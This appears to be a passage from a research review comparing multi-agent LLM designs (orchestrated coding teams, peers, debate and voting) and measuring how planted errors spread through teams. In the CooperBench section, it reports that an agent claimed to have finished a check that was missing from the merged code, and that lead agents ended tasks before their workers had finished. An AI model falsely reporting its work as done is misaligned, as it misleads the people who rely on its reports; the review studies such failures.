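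Self-organised teams also had more idle rounds and sent more messages, and the number of messages rose with team size. In one team of four, an agent announced for 13 rounds in a row that it was still blocked on one task, although it had already written and tested the code for the 11 tasks after it. Assigned teams wasted messages too. In one Gemini run on mixed tasks, 45% of the replies achieved nothing, and several only congratulated the agent that still had work to do.

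Communication between agents uses tokens. Mieczkowski and colleagues divided each team's token use by a single agent's, then subtracted the team's speed-up to get its excess. A team that uses three times the tokens to finish twice as fast has an excess of 1. The median excess was close to zero for assigned teams, but on highly serial tasks they used 5.83 times the tokens for a speed-up of 1.13. In self-organised teams, token use rose with team size, but speed-up did not.

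Peers did better in one respect, spending less time waiting for slow agents, as measured by the difference between the slowest response in a round and the average. Mieczkowski and colleagues say this is because a fast agent can take over unfinished tasks when nobody has a fixed assignment. Another reason may be that when one agent in an assigned team is working through a long chain of tasks, the others may have nothing to do but send a short note, and their quick replies lower the average and widen the gap. The wait in assigned teams was indeed longer on mixed tasks (3.91 seconds) than on parallel ones (1.73 seconds). Whatever the reason, saving about a second per round did not make up for the other delays. Taking over work might matter much more in projects where a stuck worker can hold up the rest for an hour.

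### When a model has to plan the work

The assigned teams were given a correct plan, which an orchestrator normally has to make itself. The experimenters had already divided the project into functions and recorded every dependency. Before each run, an ordinary program sorted the tasks by dependency and assigned them to agents in turn, giving each chain of dependent tasks to a single agent. No model spent time or tokens on planning, and none could divide the work badly. An orchestrator that has to make its own plan should therefore do worse than the teams in this "central" condition.

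The results for self-organised teams are also too favourable, because they exclude runs that had not finished after 80 rounds. Mieczkowski and colleagues repeated each such run up to twice and dropped it if it still failed. All 91 retries were in self-organised teams, 60 of them with GPT-5.2.

In *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, Geng and Neubig (2026) had a model plan the work. This manager agent reads the project, works out which parts depend on which, and assigns them to two or four engineer agents. Each engineer edits its own copy of the code and runs the tests. The manager then merges the changes with git, the standard program for tracking and combining versions of code. If changes conflict, the engineer that caused the conflict has to fix it. Geng and Neubig tested this on PaperBench, where agents reproduce the code of research papers, and Commit0-Lite,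 where they write Python libraries from a skeleton. The speed-ups and relative costs below are calculated from their published times and costs.

| Benchmark and model | Score, one agent | Score, team | Speed-up | Team's cost ÷ one agent's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.2 | 63.3 | 0.87 | 2.0 |
| PaperBench, MiniMax 2.5 | 10.5 | 36.1 | 0.83 | 2.4 |
| PaperBench, GLM 4.7 | 38.0 | 45.4 | 0.81 | 1.7 |
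| Commit0-Lite, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.1 | 59.1 | 0.44 | 4.3 |
| Commit0-Lite, MiniMax 2.5 | 42.3 | 57.0 | 0.39 | 2.8 |
| Commit0-Lite, GLM 4.7 | 42.9 | 46.5 | 0.63 | 2.9 |

The teams scored higher than the single agent in all six comparisons, but they were also slower each time. The gains of 25.6 and 14.7 points in Geng and Neubig's abstract both come from MiniMax 2.5. With the other two models, the teams gained between 3.6 and 7.4 points. A longer run might not have helped the single agent as much, since doubling its limit from 100 to 200 iterations helped little and sometimes lowered its score.

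*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trade-off with the newer GPT-5.6. The agents had to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy they could run but not read. A lead agent decided how many workers to use, typically four or five. The teams scored higher than a single agent but cost three to seven times as much and took 1.4 to 3.8 times as long.

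The fastest of these teams had a lead that was given few instructions on when to delegate and kept working while its workers ran. It scored about six points lower than a team whose lead stopped and waited. In the runs that Samway and colleagues inspected, the lead often acted on partial results or ended the task before its workers had finished. Telling the lead to collect every report before acting closed the gap in scores, but these teams took 3.1 times as long as a single agent.

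Beyond four, extra workers who wrote code brought no further gain, because they split the program into more files that the lead had to fit together. Extra workers who explored the program before anyone wrote code continued to help. Using workers only for this exploration gave the same score as using them throughout, at half the cost. That result depends on the task. On Commit0-Lite, where the skeleton already supplies most of the plan, workers were most useful for writing code.

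In both studies, the teams did more work than the single agent and produced better results, so neither measures speed alone. Still, planning and combining the work can easily take an orchestrator as much time as the parallel workers save.

### Pairs of agents with overlapping tasks

In Mieczkowski and colleagues' experiment, each function had its own file, so a good assignment could keep agents from interfering with each other's work. Assignment can't prevent interference when two pieces of work require changes to the same code. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation with 652 tasks based on 12 open-source programming libraries.

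Each task gives two agents different features to add to the same code. One might change how a program saves images while the other adds backups to the same saving step. Each agent sees only its own feature and works on a separate copy, but the two can message each other at any time. Software then merges their changes, and the pair succeeds only if the merged code passes the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent adds both features. The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines, and Khatua and colleagues checked that all the features in a set can work together.

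| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3 30B | 6% | 5% |

The overall success rate fell from 32% to 17%, with the widest gap on tasks of medium difficulty. Khatua and colleagues add a comparison with human developers in the version of the paper for the October 2026 Conference on Language Modeling. Pairs of developers solved nine in ten tasks under the same constraints, so dividing the work does not in itself make the tasks impossible. Pairs of agents running the best models failed about half the time, even when each agent could complete its own feature alone.

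On 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Part of this decline is expected if each additional agent brings another feature that has to work. But if each feature failed independently at the rate implied by the two-agent result, success would still be about 57% with three agents and 47% with four. *CoCoBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents plan physical tasks together, shows a milder decline, from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four.

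Sending messages did not significantly raise success on CooperBench, although agents spent up to 20% of their steps on it. The messages did help agents avoid editing the same lines. Pairs that exchanged a plan in their first turn had conflicts in 29.4% of runs, compared with 51.5% for the others. But two features can be incompatible even when agents edit different lines. In one failed run, the agents agreed exactly who would edit which lines but never discussed what values their code should use.

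Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42% of them, an agent had information about its partner's work but proceeded as if that work did not exist. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had said it would. One said it would add a check at particular lines and later reported it had finished, but the check was missing from the merged code. Its partner could not see this before the merge because the two were working on separate copies. In the remaining 26%, agents communicated poorly, for example by leaving a direct question unanswered. Rewriting the instructions to address such failures improved results only marginally.

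These failures are relevant to both arrangements. The agents received their tasks from outside, as they would from an orchestrator, but still had to agree on how their parts would fit together. An orchestrator that assigns overlapping work and then does not intervene would face the same problem.

### Newer models and better tools

The gap is smaller in later runs that the CooperBench project released. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 solved 55.5% of the tasks alone and 50.5% as two peers that could share their code through git. The loss is about five percentage points, compared with 20 for GPT-5. Both the model and the tools had changed, so either or both could explain the smaller loss. A team with a lead agent solved 61.8%, more than the single agent and about 11 points more than the peers. This is some of the better evidence for an orchestrator, since it comes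 from hundreds of tasks whose parts interact.

But peers can also do well if software enforces their agreements. Du and colleagues' system, Relic, lets agents propose rules after something goes wrong. A rule might require anyone who changes a shared interface to provide up-to-date test results before the change is accepted. Once the group adopts a rule, the software checks that agents follow it and can block a change that breaks it. This addresses the broken promises in CooperBench, because agents no longer have to rely on their partners' claims about finished work.

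| CooperBench tasks | One agent | Two peers with git | Team with a lead | Two peers with Relic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 616 with a result for Relic | 56.8% | 51.5% | 63.5% | 63.0% |
| 469 left after exclusions | 66.3% | 59.1% | 74.4% | 79.1% |

On the larger set, Relic's peers did about as well as the team with a lead. They did better only after Du and colleagues excluded 183 of the 652 tasks as faulty, mostly because the tests required something that the instructions did not mention or left open. Many of the faults look real. For example, one set of tests requires support for a file format that the instructions do not require. But the exclusions helped Relic far more than the other systems. Relic had solved only about one in eight of the excluded tasks for which it had a result, while each of the others had solved more than one in four. The larger set is therefore the safer comparison.

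In a smaller test on 47 tasks, all the agents ran Claude Opus 4.6. One agent solved 26, two ordinary peers solved 13, and two peers with Relic solved 28. The difference between 26 and 28 could easily be chance, but the increase from 13 to 28 is large. Ordinary peers still solved only half as many tasks as one agent, so a newer model does not remove the problem by itself.

Du and colleagues also tested whether written rules are enough by giving new teams the same rules either as text alone or as text with enforcement. Teams with enforcement passed 41.2% of tests, teams with text alone passed 34.6%, and teams with no inherited rules passed 25.4%. The size of the benefit from enforcement is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0.7 to 15.6 percentage points.

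Other developers try to prevent conflicts before the agents start. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) treats coordination as a scheduling problem. Its planner gives agents that run at the same time separate parts of the code, and merges a change to a shared interface before any work that depends on it. *Claim Plane* (2026) has agents declare their intended changes before making them, but leaves its main test, on 30 pairs of CooperBench features, to a later paper. Such methods aim to recreate the conditions under which assigned teams did well in Mieczkowski and colleagues' experiment. They work only if the planner knows in advance which parts of the code each task will touch and the agents stay within them.

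## Debate and voting among equal agents

Peers can all attempt the same question instead of dividing a task. If their answers differ, they can either debate until they agree or take a vote, with no agent in charge. Researchers have tested both methods on copies of a model since 2023, mostly using exam questions and mathematics problems with one right answer.

### How a debate works

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard debate procedure. Several copies of a model first answer the question separately. The software then adds the other agents' answers and reasoning to each agent's context and asks for an updated answer. It repeats this step for a fixed number of rounds, and by the end the agents nearly always agree. If they don't, most later systems take a vote.

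In one example of debate, two agents had to count the gems in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent guessed the number of rubies and answered 225. The other calculated 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, for a total of 595 gems. After reading this solution, the first agent corrected its ruby count but miscounted the emeralds and answered 560. After another exchange, it also answered 595.

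The original experiments used GPT-3.5, usually with three agents and two rounds. Debate raised accuracy from 67.0% to 81.8% on sums with six numbers, from 77.0% to 85.0% on grade-school mathematics, and from 63.9% to 71.1% on exam questions. Majority voting scored 69.0% on the sums and 81.0% on the grade-school problems. With only 100 problems in each test, debate's four-point lead over voting in grade-school mathematics could easily be due to chance. Its lead of nearly 13 points on the sums is more convincing, although each debating agent wrote at least two answers and each voter only one.

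In some debates the agents reached the right answer even though all of them had started with a wrong one, while in others they converged on a wrong answer and confidently confirmed it. Du and colleagues describe the agents as fairly "agreeable" and found that using prompts to make them more stubborn led to longer debates and better answers.

Most later work closely follows this design. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a review of 141 studies, found that every agent usually reads every other agent's full answer and the debate ends with a vote. Researchers use this setup by convention and have rarely compared it with alternatives.

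### Voting and shared errors

In majority voting, the developer asks the model the same question several times and takes the most common answer. This is an independent system with a vote at the end. It uses less compute than a debate because no agent has to read the others' answers or write a second one.

Suppose each agent is right 70% of the time, their errors are independent, and there is only one wrong answer to choose. Three voters get the right result if at least two of them are right:

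0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 78.4%.

Five voters reach 83.7%. But if the agents always make their mistakes together, the vote stays at 70% however many of them take part.

Copies of one model fall somewhere in between. Because they have the same weights, when one copy gets a question wrong, the others are likely to get it wrong too. Suppose a model always fails on a fifth of the questions and is right 87.5% of the time on the rest. Its average is still 70%, but three voters now reach only 76.6% and five reach 78.7%. Adding voters corrects more of the occasional mistakes, but accuracy can't exceed 80% because every copy fails on the same fifth of the questions.

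Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, express this loss as an effective number of voters:

*N*eff = *N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*),

where *N* is the number of agents and *ρ* measures how strongly their answers are correlated. Five agents with a correlation of 0.5 count as only 1.7 independent voters. As *N* grows, the effective number approaches 1/*ρ*, so with a correlation of just 0.1, a million copies count as about ten. The formula comes from an upper limit on the vote's error rate, so it does not give the exact accuracy. But it does show why a vote among a very large number of copies might be little better than a vote among a few.

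### Whether debate beats a vote

The first broad comparison was less favourable to debate than the original experiments. In *Should we be going MAD?*, Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023) compared several debate designs with several cheaper methods on seven sets of questions, mainly using GPT-3.5. No method scored highest on every set. On the medical exam questions of MedQA, Medprompt, which pools repeated answers without debate, scored 65%, the best debate design 64% and a majority vote 60%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, a single agent scored 33% and the best standard debate design 29%.

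The performance of debate also depended heavily on its settings. In one design, an "angel" proposes an answer, a "devil" disputes it and a judge decides. This was the weakest method on MedQA until Smit and colleagues told the devil to agree 90% of the time, which made it the strongest. They chose that setting partly using MedQA questions, so the gain may be somewhat inflated. More disagreement worked better on arithmetic problems designed to have a tempting wrong answer. A developer would therefore have to know what kind of mistake to expect before choosing how much the agents should disagree.

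*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated the effect of discussion from the effect of having several answers by comparing a debate among five agents with a vote on the same agents' first answers. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Majority vote, no debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Debate among peers, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
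| Debate among peers, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Debate through a central agent, two rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |
| Debate through a central agent, five rounds | 66.7% | 56.7% |

Voting had the highest average score with both models, and longer debates among peers did worse than shorter ones. With Qwen, voting's lead over two rounds of debate came entirely from the simple arithmetic benchmark, where voting scored 99% and debate scored 76%. On the other six benchmarks, voting averaged 73.2% and debate averaged 73.4%. With Llama, voting still led by about 2.5 points when arithmetic was excluded.

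In the centralized version, one agent reads the others' answers in each round and writes the updated answer. With both models, this version scored below a single agent. The result is weak evidence about orchestrators in general, because these questions give a central agent no work to divide. But it shows that a small model can combine five answers less accurately than a simple vote count does.

The pattern was similar on two of the benchmarks with a larger model, Qwen2.5 32B. A single agent solved 75.7% of grade-school mathematics problems, compared with 94.0% for two rounds of debate and 94.3% for a vote. A comparison with the single agent alone would have made debate look very effective.

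### Why an average debate may change nothing

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. They prove that, under certain assumptions, an agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale, meaning that its expected value stays the same from round to round. Individual debates can move an agent towards the truth or away from it, but on average these movements cancel.

An urn of coloured balls illustrates the proof. Suppose an agent's belief is an urn with seven balls for the right answer and three for a wrong one. It answers by drawing a ball at random and putting it back, so it is right 70% of the time. When it reads a peer's answer, it adds one ball for that answer. An equally good peer gives the right answer 70% of the time, which raises the agent's share of correct balls to 8/11, or 72.7%. The other 30% of the time the share falls to 7/11, or 63.6%. The average is

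0.7 × 8/11 + 0.3 × 7/11 = 0.7,

exactly the value before the debate.

Debate can even make the final vote slightly less accurate. If five such agents all add a ball for each of the five first answers, including their own, their average belief is still 70%. But because they all add the same balls, an unlucky set of first answers shifts them all in the wrong direction. A vote among the five is right 83.7% of the time before the debate and 82.6% after one round.

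The proof assumes that each agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it listens to, which is reasonable for copies of one model that have read the same text and can all see each other's answers. It also assumes that agents only count answers and weight them equally. This is much less realistic, because in the treasure-chest debate the first agent could check the second one's subtraction. An agent that can tell sound reasoning from unsound would in effect add more balls for right answers, so its belief in them would tend to rise.

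In Choi and colleagues' experiments, the average accuracy of the five agents hardly changed over the rounds of debate, so any ability to recognise good reasoning did not help much. The models were small, however, and better reasoners might gain more from reading their peers' answers.

They also used an answer key to stop agents from abandoning right answers. This raised Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy after five rounds to 82.9%, compared with 76.9% for voting. So agents often abandoned right answers that had appeared during the debates. Without an answer key, the best substitute was to pull agents towards the majority's answer. That raised the accuracy of two-round debate to 76.3%, still no better than voting at the start.

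### Debate with an equal amount of thinking

Tran and Kiela's comparison under equal thinking budgets includes debate as one of five team designs. They used two sets of questions that require several facts in sequence, FRAMES and MuSiQue, and models from three families: Qwen3, a Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, and Gemini 2.5. All of these can reason at length before they answer. In the debate design, two agents answered separately and criticised each other's answers, and a further step chose the final answer. In the other designs, workers

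- took the steps of a plan in order (sequential),
- solved separate parts at the same time (subtasks),
- worked on the whole question in different roles, such as solver and sceptic (roles), or
- answered independently before a judge chose the best answer (ensemble).

The table gives average accuracy over both datasets and four models.

| Thinking-token budget | Single agent | Debate | Roles | Ensemble | Subtasks | Sequential |
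|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% | 36.3% | 28.0% | 32.2% | 36.4% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% | 38.1% | 33.3% | 36.9% | 37.9% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 39.9% | 38.7% |

With 1,000 tokens, the single agent led by at least three points. With 10,000, three of the team designs nearly matched it. Most teams did better than the single agent at the smallest budget, but Tran and Kiela set that result aside because 100 tokens are too few for useful reasoning. The title's claim that single agents outperform teams therefore fits the middle budgets best. With large budgets, debate was on average no better than a single agent and at most slightly worse.

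Debate was the most consistent of the team designs and sometimes beat the single agent. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue and a budget of 5,000 tokens, debate scored 47.0% and the ordinary single agent scored 41.9%. Part of this gap seems to come from how much reasoning the single agent did by default. When Tran and Kiela prompted it to consider different readings of the question first, it scored 45.5%.

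The budgets were only upper limits. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, a single Gemini 2.5 Flash agent typically wrote 200 to 300 tokens of visible thought, while the sequential team wrote about twice as many. The team was still wrong more often. Only the single agent was right on 124 questions, and only the team was right on 72. The team mentioned about twice as many people, places and other entities in its reasoning, but often drifted from the question.

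Tran and Kiela's theoretical argument makes an exception for an agent that uses its context poorly, and they tested this exception by damaging the text that Qwen3 received. The sequential team overtook the single agent when they replaced 70% of the tokens with random ones or with blanks, but the single agent kept a small lead when they deleted the same share or added irrelevant sentences. The exception thus seems to apply more when misleading material hides the relevant facts than when the text is incomplete. They didn't run this test on debating agents.

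In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) compared five arrangements of the newer Claude Opus 4.6, giving each the same information rather than the same thinking budget. Without web access, each arrangement forecast the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions from a prediction market. No difference between two arrangements remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons, though a sample of 100 questions can rule out only large differences.

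### Whether peers listen to the one who knows

Voting gives every agent the same weight, which is a disadvantage when one knows more. Discussion could correct this if the others recognised the expert and deferred to it. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested this with teams of four that discussed a problem for four rounds and then voted.

Some of the tasks come from psychology experiments on human teams. In one, the team has crash-landed on the Moon and must rank 15 items by how useful they are for survival. Only one agent, the expert, received NASA's reasoning about each item. The teams ran Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini or a mixture, so in many cases the expert was a copy of the same model as its peers, but with more information. Copies in a large population would also come to differ through the information they receive.

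The teams' rankings had 79% more error than the expert's own ranking. Telling the teams which agent was the expert did not help, as their rankings then had 82% more error than the expert's. In a similar task about a shipwreck, the figures were 56% when the teams were not told and 59% when they were. Earlier experiments found that human teams usually match their expert once they know who it is.

In the transcripts, the other agents tended to treat the expert's view as one opinion among several. In one discussion, the expert explained that a heating unit was of little use because the team would be on the sunlit side of the Moon in heated spacesuits. Another agent acknowledged the point and proposed ranking it eighth as a compromise. On two of the three psychology tasks, teams whose members compromised more made larger errors, and teams that deferred more to the expert made smaller ones. The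 gap between team and expert grew as Pappu and colleagues enlarged the teams from two agents to four and eight. The same averaging also limited the harm done by a member instructed to sabotage the group.

They then gave teams of different models 100 questions from each of five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Vote without discussion | Team discussion | Best single model | Team told who knows most | At least one member right |
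|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 83.0% | 86.0% | 86.5% | 86.0% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 73.0% | 76.0% | 78.0% | 83.0% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 44.0% | 51.0% | 52.0% | 60.0% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14.0% | 28.0% | 29.0% | 36.0% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 61.0% | 63.0% | 73.5% | 75.0% | 79.0% |

The abstract's claim that teams lose up to 41.1% "even when explicitly told who the expert is" is misleading in two ways. The 41.1% is a loss against the ideal system in the last column, which picks a correct member whenever there is one. It also comes from teams that were not told who the expert was. Teams that were told lost at most about 24% against the same ideal.

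Ordinary teams scored half a point to two points below the best single model on four benchmarks and 10.5 points below it on MATH-500. Teams that knew which member was best on each question beat that model on four of the five benchmarks, but this information would not be available in practice because the researchers needed the correct answers to work it out. For a developer who knows which model is strongest overall, using that model alone is simpler and at least as accurate as using an ordinary team.

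These results are also some of the better evidence for discussion, because the teams scored higher than a plain vote on all five benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, discussion raised the score from 14% to 28%. Discussion gives a member who is right a chance to persuade the others when most of them are wrong, which a vote does not.

### Conditions under which debate helps

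Using different models is one way to break the symmetry that the martingale proof assumes. In a small test by Du and colleagues, Google's Bard solved 11 of 20 mathematics problems, ChatGPT solved 14, and the two solved 17 when they debated. On one problem, both began with wrong answers, and ChatGPT found the right one after reading Bard's faulty solution. Agents can also break the symmetry by gathering different evidence, as the peers in Kim and colleagues' finance tasks could by searching separately. Giving copies of one model different job titles works less well. In Choi and colleagues' tests, debate among such copies scored about two points higher than voting on medical questions but 13 points lower on grade-school mathematics.

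The instructions agents receive also affect how well debate works. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, found that agents told to win an argument produce misleading messages, while agents told to reach consensus drop useful disagreements too early. Telling agents to help each other with truthful, informative messages worked better than earlier forms of debate at finding errors, with several pairs of different models. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) also reports that cooperative debate beats adversarial debate, and that Du and colleagues' original procedure beats a single agent on most datasets. However, the 32B results show that it is easier for debate to beat a single agent than to beat a vote.

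Debate should also help more when a correct solution is easy to check. A peer can verify a subtraction or run a computer program, but it may have no way to test a claim about an obscure date. Even when checking is easy, debate may not be better than other methods. If a program can test the answers, a developer can generate many independently and keep one that passes.

Giovannelli (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, argues nearly the opposite, that debate is most valuable on questions where better reasoning could overturn any position, such as ethical questions. Voting is a poor way to settle such questions, but it is also hard to measure whether a debate has improved the answer.

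Confidence could help agents decide whom to believe. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) extends the martingale model to show that belief in the right answer rises on average if agents give more weight to confident peers and confidence correlates with being right. In the urn example, if a right answer adds two balls and a wrong one adds one, the expected belief rises from 70% to 71.6% after one peer's answer. But when Du and colleagues asked agents how sure they were, the agents reported high confidence in all their answers, including contradictory ones, so stated confidence of this kind would not be useful as a weight.

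Training can address the problem more directly. Liu and colleagues had a model write several solutions to a mathematics problem, showed it two of them, often with different answers, and rewarded it if its next answer was correct. This teaches the model to judge solutions as well as write them. When trained this way, reasoning models with three to eight billion parameters did better, both in debate and alone, than models trained only to solve problems.

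The theory also explains why accuracy can rise in the first round or two of debate and then decline, even when the agents are good critics. Each round adds less to an agent's belief than the one before, because the agent already holds more evidence. Meanwhile, the agents read more of the same text, so their answers become more correlated and the effective number of voters falls.

The newest work uses debate only for the questions that need it. In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026), one agent answers first, and the system measures its confidence from the probabilities the model gave to the answer's tokens, rather than asking the agent how sure it is. If confidence is high, the system stops. Otherwise, a second agent challenges the answer and the first revises it. If the first agent's confidence is still low, it consults another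 agent.

Yoa and colleagues report that this design matches or beats ordinary debate while using only about 1.3 times as many tokens as a single agent. They also prove that it should raise accuracy, but the proof assumes that the consulted agents will sometimes have the right answer and that the first agent will benefit from seeing it. Critics of debate dispute much of this. The agents are also not equal in this design, since one leads throughout and the others only advise it.

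## How a planted error spreads through a team

The record of a failed run may show an early mistake, but it can't show whether the team would have succeeded without it. Hard tasks tend to produce more mistakes and more failures, so the two occur together even when the mistakes do no harm. Annotators of failed runs often name weak checking as a cause, but the record can't show that a better check would have prevented the failure.

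Researchers can measure what an error does by planting one. They run the same task with and without it, keep everything else the same, and compare the results. In the company report, they could put the half-year figure for Company 7 into one worker's message and see whether the final comparison changes. They need many pairs of runs, because results vary by chance. The method doesn't measure how often agents make such errors themselves, and planted errors may be easier or harder to notice than natural ones.

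### A simple model of errors and checks

Suppose *n* workers each make an error with probability *p*, and a single error in the final result makes it a failure. Without any checking, the chance of failure is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If a coordinator catches and corrects a share *d* of the errors, the chance falls to

1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *d*))^*n*.

If ten workers each err 5% of the time, a coordinator that catches 80% of the errors lowers the chance of failure from 40.1% to 9.6%.

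The coordinator can also spoil the task itself, for example by copying a correct figure wrongly into the final table. If this happens with probability *q*, the chance of failure is

1 − (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*(1 − *d*))^*n*.

If the coordinator itself spoils 5% of tasks (*q* = 5%), the team's failure rate rises from 9.6% to 14.1%. Even if the coordinator caught every worker's error, the team would still fail 5% of the time. But the coordinator would have to spoil about a third of all tasks before the team did better without it.

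Larger teams need much better checking. With 100 workers and the same 80% catch rate, at least one error survives in 63% of tasks. To keep that figure at 10%, the coordinator would have to catch about 98% of errors with 100 workers and 99.8% with 1,000.

The formulas apply whether one agent or several do the checking. Three peers who each caught 42% of errors independently would together catch about 80%, as many as the coordinator does. An orchestrator therefore does better in the model only if it catches more errors than peers would. Kim and colleagues' amplification values of 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralized ones can't show whether it does, because they estimate extra work rather than the share of errors caught.

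The model assumes that

- all workers are equally likely to err, and err independently of each other,
- any surviving error ruins the result,
- the coordinator is equally likely to catch every error, and
- corrections never introduce new errors.

As with voting, identical copies break the assumption of independence. If ten copies always erred together, errors would occur in only 5% of tasks instead of 40.1%. But in those tasks all ten would make the same error, so a coordinator comparing their results would find no disagreement.

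A coordinator that runs the same model as its workers is also likely to miss the mistakes they tend to make. Suppose it can't recognise half of their errors and catches 80% of the rest. It then catches 40% of their errors overall, and the chance of failure is 26.3%, compared with 9.6% if it caught 80% of all their errors. Neither figure includes the coordinator's own mistakes.

Adding a second checker also helps less when the two checkers tend to miss the same errors. If each misses 20% of errors independently, only 4% get past both, and the ten-worker team fails 2.0% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, 12% get past both and the team fails 5.8% of the time. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, derives limits on how far a second approval can suppress errors, which also depend on how correlated the errors are.

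### Errors that reach one agent or all of them

The difference between separate and shared errors is large in practice. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) planted factual errors in the material for questions that require several documents to answer. They tested three Qwen models in six team designs, including a chain, a vote, a debate and a hierarchy. In some runs the error reached every agent that received the shared input, and in others it reached only one.

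Average accuracy across the six designs fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when the error was in the shared text, but by only about two to four points when one agent received it. The strongest model was the most accurate without errors but still lost 21 to 33 points when the shared text contained them. Most teams coped with one misinformed agent, whatever their structure, but having several agents gave little protection against an error they had all read.

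Both central and peer systems can spread errors this way. An orchestrator can give every worker the wrong financial year, or every peer can read the same wrong entry in a shared table. Yu and colleagues did not test either case directly.

A team's structure affected how much accuracy it lost. With Qwen2.5 14B, an error in the shared text cut accuracy from 38% to 8% in a team with dense links between agents, but only from 34% to 28% in a team that worked in rounds of feedback.

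Yu and colleagues also tried to predict how far an error would spread from measurements of individual agents. They ran each task with and without the error and had another model score how much the agent's input and output changed. The scores cover factual errors, invented content, departures from the source and irrelevant material. They then fitted two relations for each agent:

*x*in = *A* *f* and *x*out = *M* *x*in.

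Here *f* lists the changes in the source text and in messages from earlier agents, *x*in is the resulting change in the agent's input, and *x*out is the change in its output. The matrix *A* describes how the changes enter the input, and *M* describes how strongly the agent passes them on. To predict the effect on the final answer, the method feeds each agent's predicted output into the next agent's input.

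With only one kind of error, the matrices reduce to single numbers. If a worker passes on half of the change it receives and an orchestrator passes on 40%, the final answer shows 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 of the original change. If the error reaches the orchestrator through two such workers, the effects add up to 0.4. The fitted numbers are never negative, so a worker with correct information can't cancel the error in this formula. Its influence can only appear as a smaller fraction passed on by the orchestrator.

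The predicted and measured amounts of spread had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.85, compared with 0.36 to 0.58 for a simpler method that related the first error directly to the final answer. The full method was better at ranking cases than at predicting the size of the change, where its average error was only slightly smaller than the simpler method's (0.22 to 0.24, compared with 0.25 to 0.26). It predicts how much the content changes, not the chance that the answer is wrong. The scoring model wasn't fully blind, since its input included information about the planted error and an instruction to ignore it.

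If such predictions held for larger teams, researchers could measure a few agents to estimate how errors spread through thousands. So far Yu and colleagues have tested the method only on fixed workflows with models from one family.

### Two studies that rank the structures differently

An older study gives the clearest support for hierarchy. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made one agent faulty in each of six existing systems. Two were chains, two were flat (agents message each other as peers), and two were hierarchical. They tested the systems with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on programming, mathematics, translation and judging text quality.

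Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, planted faults in messages rather than in agents. They dropped, delayed, shortened or corrupted single messages in more than 29,000 runs on 100 tasks, using three recent models from DeepSeek and Qwen. Their ranking is nearly the reverse.

| Study and measure | Chain | Flat | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues: average loss with one faulty agent | 23.7% | 10.5% | 5.5% |
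| Zhou and colleagues: tasks solved despite a faulty message | 3.3% | 53.0% | 3.2% |

The labels "hierarchical" and "flat" don't fully describe how the agents work together. In one of Huang and colleagues' hierarchical systems, two debaters answer the same question and a judge decides between them. When one debater is faulty, the judge still sees an answer from the other. In one of the flat systems, a single agent writes every answer while its partner only gives instructions. Huang and colleagues made the writer faulty, so its partner had no second answer to compare with the writer's.

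Zhou and colleagues' flat system is their chain plus a link that carries the worker's evidence straight to the agent that makes the decision. It is therefore not a team of peers in the usual sense. Their hierarchical system has one supervisor and one worker, so the evidence can reach the supervisor by only one route.

In both studies, the most robust design gave the deciding agent a second source that the fault had not affected. When Zhou and colleagues dropped the message that handed over the evidence, an additional link raised success by about 66.5 percentage points. When the fault came earlier, before the two routes separated, the gain was below 0.7 points. Changing the routes recovered 19.3% to 27.0% of failures, while changing the model recovered at most 4.5%.

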